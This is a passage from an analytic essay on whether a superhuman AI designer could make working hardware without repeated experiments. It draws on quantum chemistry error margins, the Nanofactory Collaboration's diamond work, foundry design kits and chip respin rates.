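Physicists approximate instead, and more accurate approximations take much more computing time. If a fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons, it takes about 17 hours for 1,000, because the time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, whose time grows with the fourth power, might take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and nearly two years for 1,000. In a comparison from 2006, a method of this more accurate kind was still off by 8% for diamond's band gap. The band gap is the range of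 energies that electrons in a material can't have, and transistors depend on it. Chip designers don't have to calculate silicon's band gap, because people measured it long ago.

Small errors can matter a great deal in chemistry. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to

exp(−E / kT)

where E is the energy barrier the atoms must cross and kT, a measure of the energy of heat, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. A calculation that gets the barrier wrong by 0.1 electronvolts gets the rate wrong by a factor of almost 50.

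This calculation also supports Drexler's case, because an engineer can choose reactions with wide margins. If the barrier to an unwanted reaction is 0.5 electronvolts higher than the barrier to the intended one, the intended reaction is about 250 million times as fast. If the true difference is 0.1 electronvolts smaller than calculated, the intended reaction is still about 5 million times as fast. Digital logic tolerates electrical noise similarly. But a margin protects only against unwanted reactions that the designer has thought of.

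Readers of titotal's work often reply by citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Protein folding also looked too complicated to calculate, and AlphaFold predicted many structures well without solving the quantum equations. It learned from structures that experimenters had already measured. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence for the weak claim, that AI can use old experiments to replace many new ones, but poor evidence that AI could replace experiments where nobody has collected the data. A molecular machine also depends on how its proteins move and what they stick to, and only some of this can be worked out from a predicted structure.

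Other readers argued that proving one method too slow doesn't rule out a shortcut that nobody has considered. They are right, and AI has found many such shortcuts since 2023. But the same argument applies to any engineering problem, so it gives no reason to expect a shortcut for a particular machine.

### The attempt to build with diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration is the closest thing to a test of the strong claim for molecular machines. Freitas, Merkle and others started it in the early 2000s to build a factory that would assemble diamond-like materials atom by atom. They expected to be able to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everyone involved worked on theory.

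One of their designs was a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small can't simply let go of its load, because chemical bonds hold the atoms to it. titotal explains that in the simulations, the pair bonded easily to the surface but often came away again when the tool pulled back. A version of the tool with germanium atoms failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium version worked every time. titotal finds this hard to believe but can't rule it out. Chip engineers who got two such different results would make a test structure and measure it, but nobody could make this tool.

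In 2008 Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who led the project's only experimental team, started work on real diamond. After ten months the team had only a few poor images of the surface. The main difficulty was the microscope's tip, which has to be sharp to within an atom. On silicon, experimenters can restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and had much more success, but it never assembled anything.

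titotal considers this the kind of practical problem that theorists easily miss. Yet some of the relevant knowledge already existed. Moriarty had warned in a debate in 2004 that getting a good tip took a lot of time and patience. And in 2003 a Japanese group had picked up single silicon atoms and put them back using mechanical force, according to Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. A designer who had read and understood all of this might have started with silicon and saved a year. The case therefore gives some support to the weak claim. It gives none to the idea that the same designer could have gone straight to a working nanofactory.

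Rintamaki finds that the mathematics in Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* holds up well enough to be interesting, but that experimenters have published only a handful of relevant results. The review divides the path to molecular manufacturing into five steps. Experimenters have taken the first, moving atoms precisely by mechanical means. At the time of the review, they had not yet built three-dimensional structures this way, nor had they built motors, assemblers, or an object large enough to see.

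Experiments also mattered in the field's most famous argument, in which the chemist Richard Smalley objected that atoms would stick to any tool used to move them. Drexler replied with papers in which experimenters had placed individual atoms. Those experiments answered the objection for the atoms and surfaces used, but they couldn't show that a different tool would work on diamond.

titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the pace of research in 2023. That estimate assumes no intelligence explosion, so it isn't a forecast of what a superhuman designer could do. One forum reader complained that it left the real disagreement untouched. Another asked what could count as evidence against an AI's ability to do something, if the physical difficulty of doing it didn't.

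Living cells show that molecular machines are possible. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, from the blog Soft Machines, accepts this but notes that cells work on quite different principles from scaled-down mechanical engineering. titotal thinks machines made of DNA are more promising than diamond ones, and researchers have already folded DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks. DNA is somewhat like digital logic in that a designer can use a simple rule, that each of the four bases normally pairs with only one other, to predict much of how strands will join.

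### How a foundry turns experiments into a design kit

The foundry gets the measurements in a process design kit from test wafers, which it fills with simple structures, including transistors of many sizes, memory cells and long chains of connections between layers. Engineers measure how much current each transistor carries at different voltages and temperatures, then adjust the numbers in a mathematical model until its predictions match the measurements.

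The simplest textbook model of a transistor that is switched on is

I = (k / 2) × (V − Vₜ)²

where I is the current, V is the voltage applied to the transistor's control terminal, Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which it starts to conduct, and k measures how well it conducts. Two measurements are enough to find k and Vₜ. If the current at 0.75 volts is 3.24 times the current at 0.55 volts, for example, the threshold must be 0.30 volts.

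If the true threshold were 0.33 volts, the transistor would carry about 13% less current at 0.75 volts, and the circuit would run noticeably slower than the simulation predicted. Engineers can't calculate the threshold accurately enough from physics alone, because it depends on the thickness of films only a few atoms deep and on exactly how the factory makes them. The models that foundries supply have hundreds of such numbers.

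The foundry repeats the measurements across many wafers to learn how much the transistors vary, which gives designers the slow and fast cases they must allow for. It finds its layout rules by printing wires closer and closer together until some fail. It then releases a draft of the kit and corrects it based on how early customers' test chips behave.

Some of these measurements need huge samples, however clever the engineer is. Suppose a chip has 10 billion connections between its layers and the foundry wants bad connections to ruin no more than 10% of chips. Then fewer than one connection in about 95 billion can be allowed to fail. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would have to test about 285 billion connections without finding a bad one. A large sample doesn't have to mean many rounds, though, because 29 chips contain that many connections and a wafer holds about 60 large chips.

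The rounds come from changing the process and checking the result. Intel took 22 months to get the kit for its 18A process from version 0.3 to version 1.0. At 80 to 120 days per pass through the factory, that is enough time for five to eight full passes in a row. But foundries overlap their test lots and often run wafers through only the steps they are studying, so the number of experiments is much larger. Foundries rarely publish how many test wafers they use.

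A superhuman engineer could probably shorten this work by choosing more informative test structures and trying many process settings on the same lot. It would also have records from every earlier process, though these would be less useful for a new material or transistor shape. The factory's tools set another limit. In a physicist's account quoted by the Foresight Institute, an advanced chip project at the American company TRW in the early 1980s needed more than the tools of its time could deliver, as Babbage's computer had.

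### If even chips need respins, will everything else need more?

Other hardware may need even more builds than chips do, since most chips still need a respin even though they arguably have the best models of any hardware. Whitney's comparison of chips with mechanical systems gives good reasons to expect more surprises per part in an engine than in a processor, because engine parts load, heat and shake one another.

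But chips also have far more parts than most hardware. Under the simple model used earlier, a first-pass rate of 5% implies about three serious faults per design, or about three per billion parts in a chip with a billion transistors. A machine with 10,000 parts would have the same first-pass rate only if its fault rate per part were 100,000 times as high.

That comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since most of a chip's transistors are copies. Counting separate design decisions is fairer. If a chip involves a million decisions and a machine involves 1,000, the machine will average as many serious faults as the chip only if each of its decisions is a thousand times as likely to cause one. That seems unlikely for an ordinary gearbox or pump, but it may not be for a new jet engine.

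Chips are also unusually hard to repair. An engineer can file down a metal part that doesn't fit or replace a faulty valve the same afternoon, and few people would count the result as a second build. Fixing a wire inside a chip usually requires new masks and weeks in a factory. Build counts therefore exaggerate the difference between chips and hardware that people can adjust by hand. They are also a poor measure of delay, since ten one-week rounds of a mechanical prototype take ten weeks and two five-month builds of a chip take ten months.

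Finally, many respins happen because a company chose to tape out early or wanted a better product. A prototype built to show an idea works has to meet a much lower standard than a chip for sale. For all these reasons, the low first-pass rate for chips is weak evidence that other hardware would need more builds. A better predictor is how much people have already measured about the parts and how they interact.

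### Known processes, new processes and unmeasured devices

The table sorts kinds of hardware by how much of that measurement has been done. The numbers of builds a superhuman designer would need are judgements based on the chip record, not measured results.

| Case | What the designer can use | Likely builds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design on a known process | Measured models of every part | One, sometimes two | Moderate |
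| New process | Theory and measurements from similar processes | At least two, probably several | Moderate |
| Device with no measured models | General physics and scattered experiments | Unknown, probably many | Low |

The strong claim is most plausible for a new design on a known process. Better reasoning could find most of the remaining faults, and some human teams already succeed with a single build. The same should hold for other hardware made from well-measured parts that affect one another in known ways. A circuit board of standard chips is the clearest example, and a machine made of ordinary steel parts under modest loads is probably another. A designer can make more devices fit this description by using familiar parts and wide margins, though this lowers performance somewhat.

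For a new process, the strong claim fails almost by definition, because engineers have to run the process once to measure it and at least once more to use what they learned. Human engineers need several rounds at the foundry, and the first customers still have more trouble than later ones. Outside the chip industry, the equivalents are products such as a battery with a new chemistry or a turbine blade made of a new alloy. AI could sharply cut the number of rounds in all these cases, but some measurements will stay slow. Finding out how a material ages takes time, and tests that speed up ageing with heat rely on assumptions that engineers have to check.

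For a device with no measured models, such as a nanofactory, the chip record gives only a lower bound on the number of builds needed, because chip designers always start with such models. A nanofactory would probably take at least as many builds as a new chip process, where engineers begin with machines that work. The diamond project suggests that the early builds would go into learning to make and see the parts at all.

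A designer might avoid much of this by moving in small steps, each of which provides measurements for the next. *My Critique Of Drexler* argues against expecting a sudden leap in manufacturing, which it compares to a helicopter carrying hikers to a distant valley. A designer who made that leap would lack the measurements that the smaller steps provide.

Researchers have fairly good data on the first step of Yudkowsky's protein scenario, making the proteins, because laboratories have made and studied proteins for decades and can deliver new ones in days. An AI might well get a useful protein on its first or second attempt. The later step, in which those proteins build a machine out of materials no cell has ever used, is much more doubtful.
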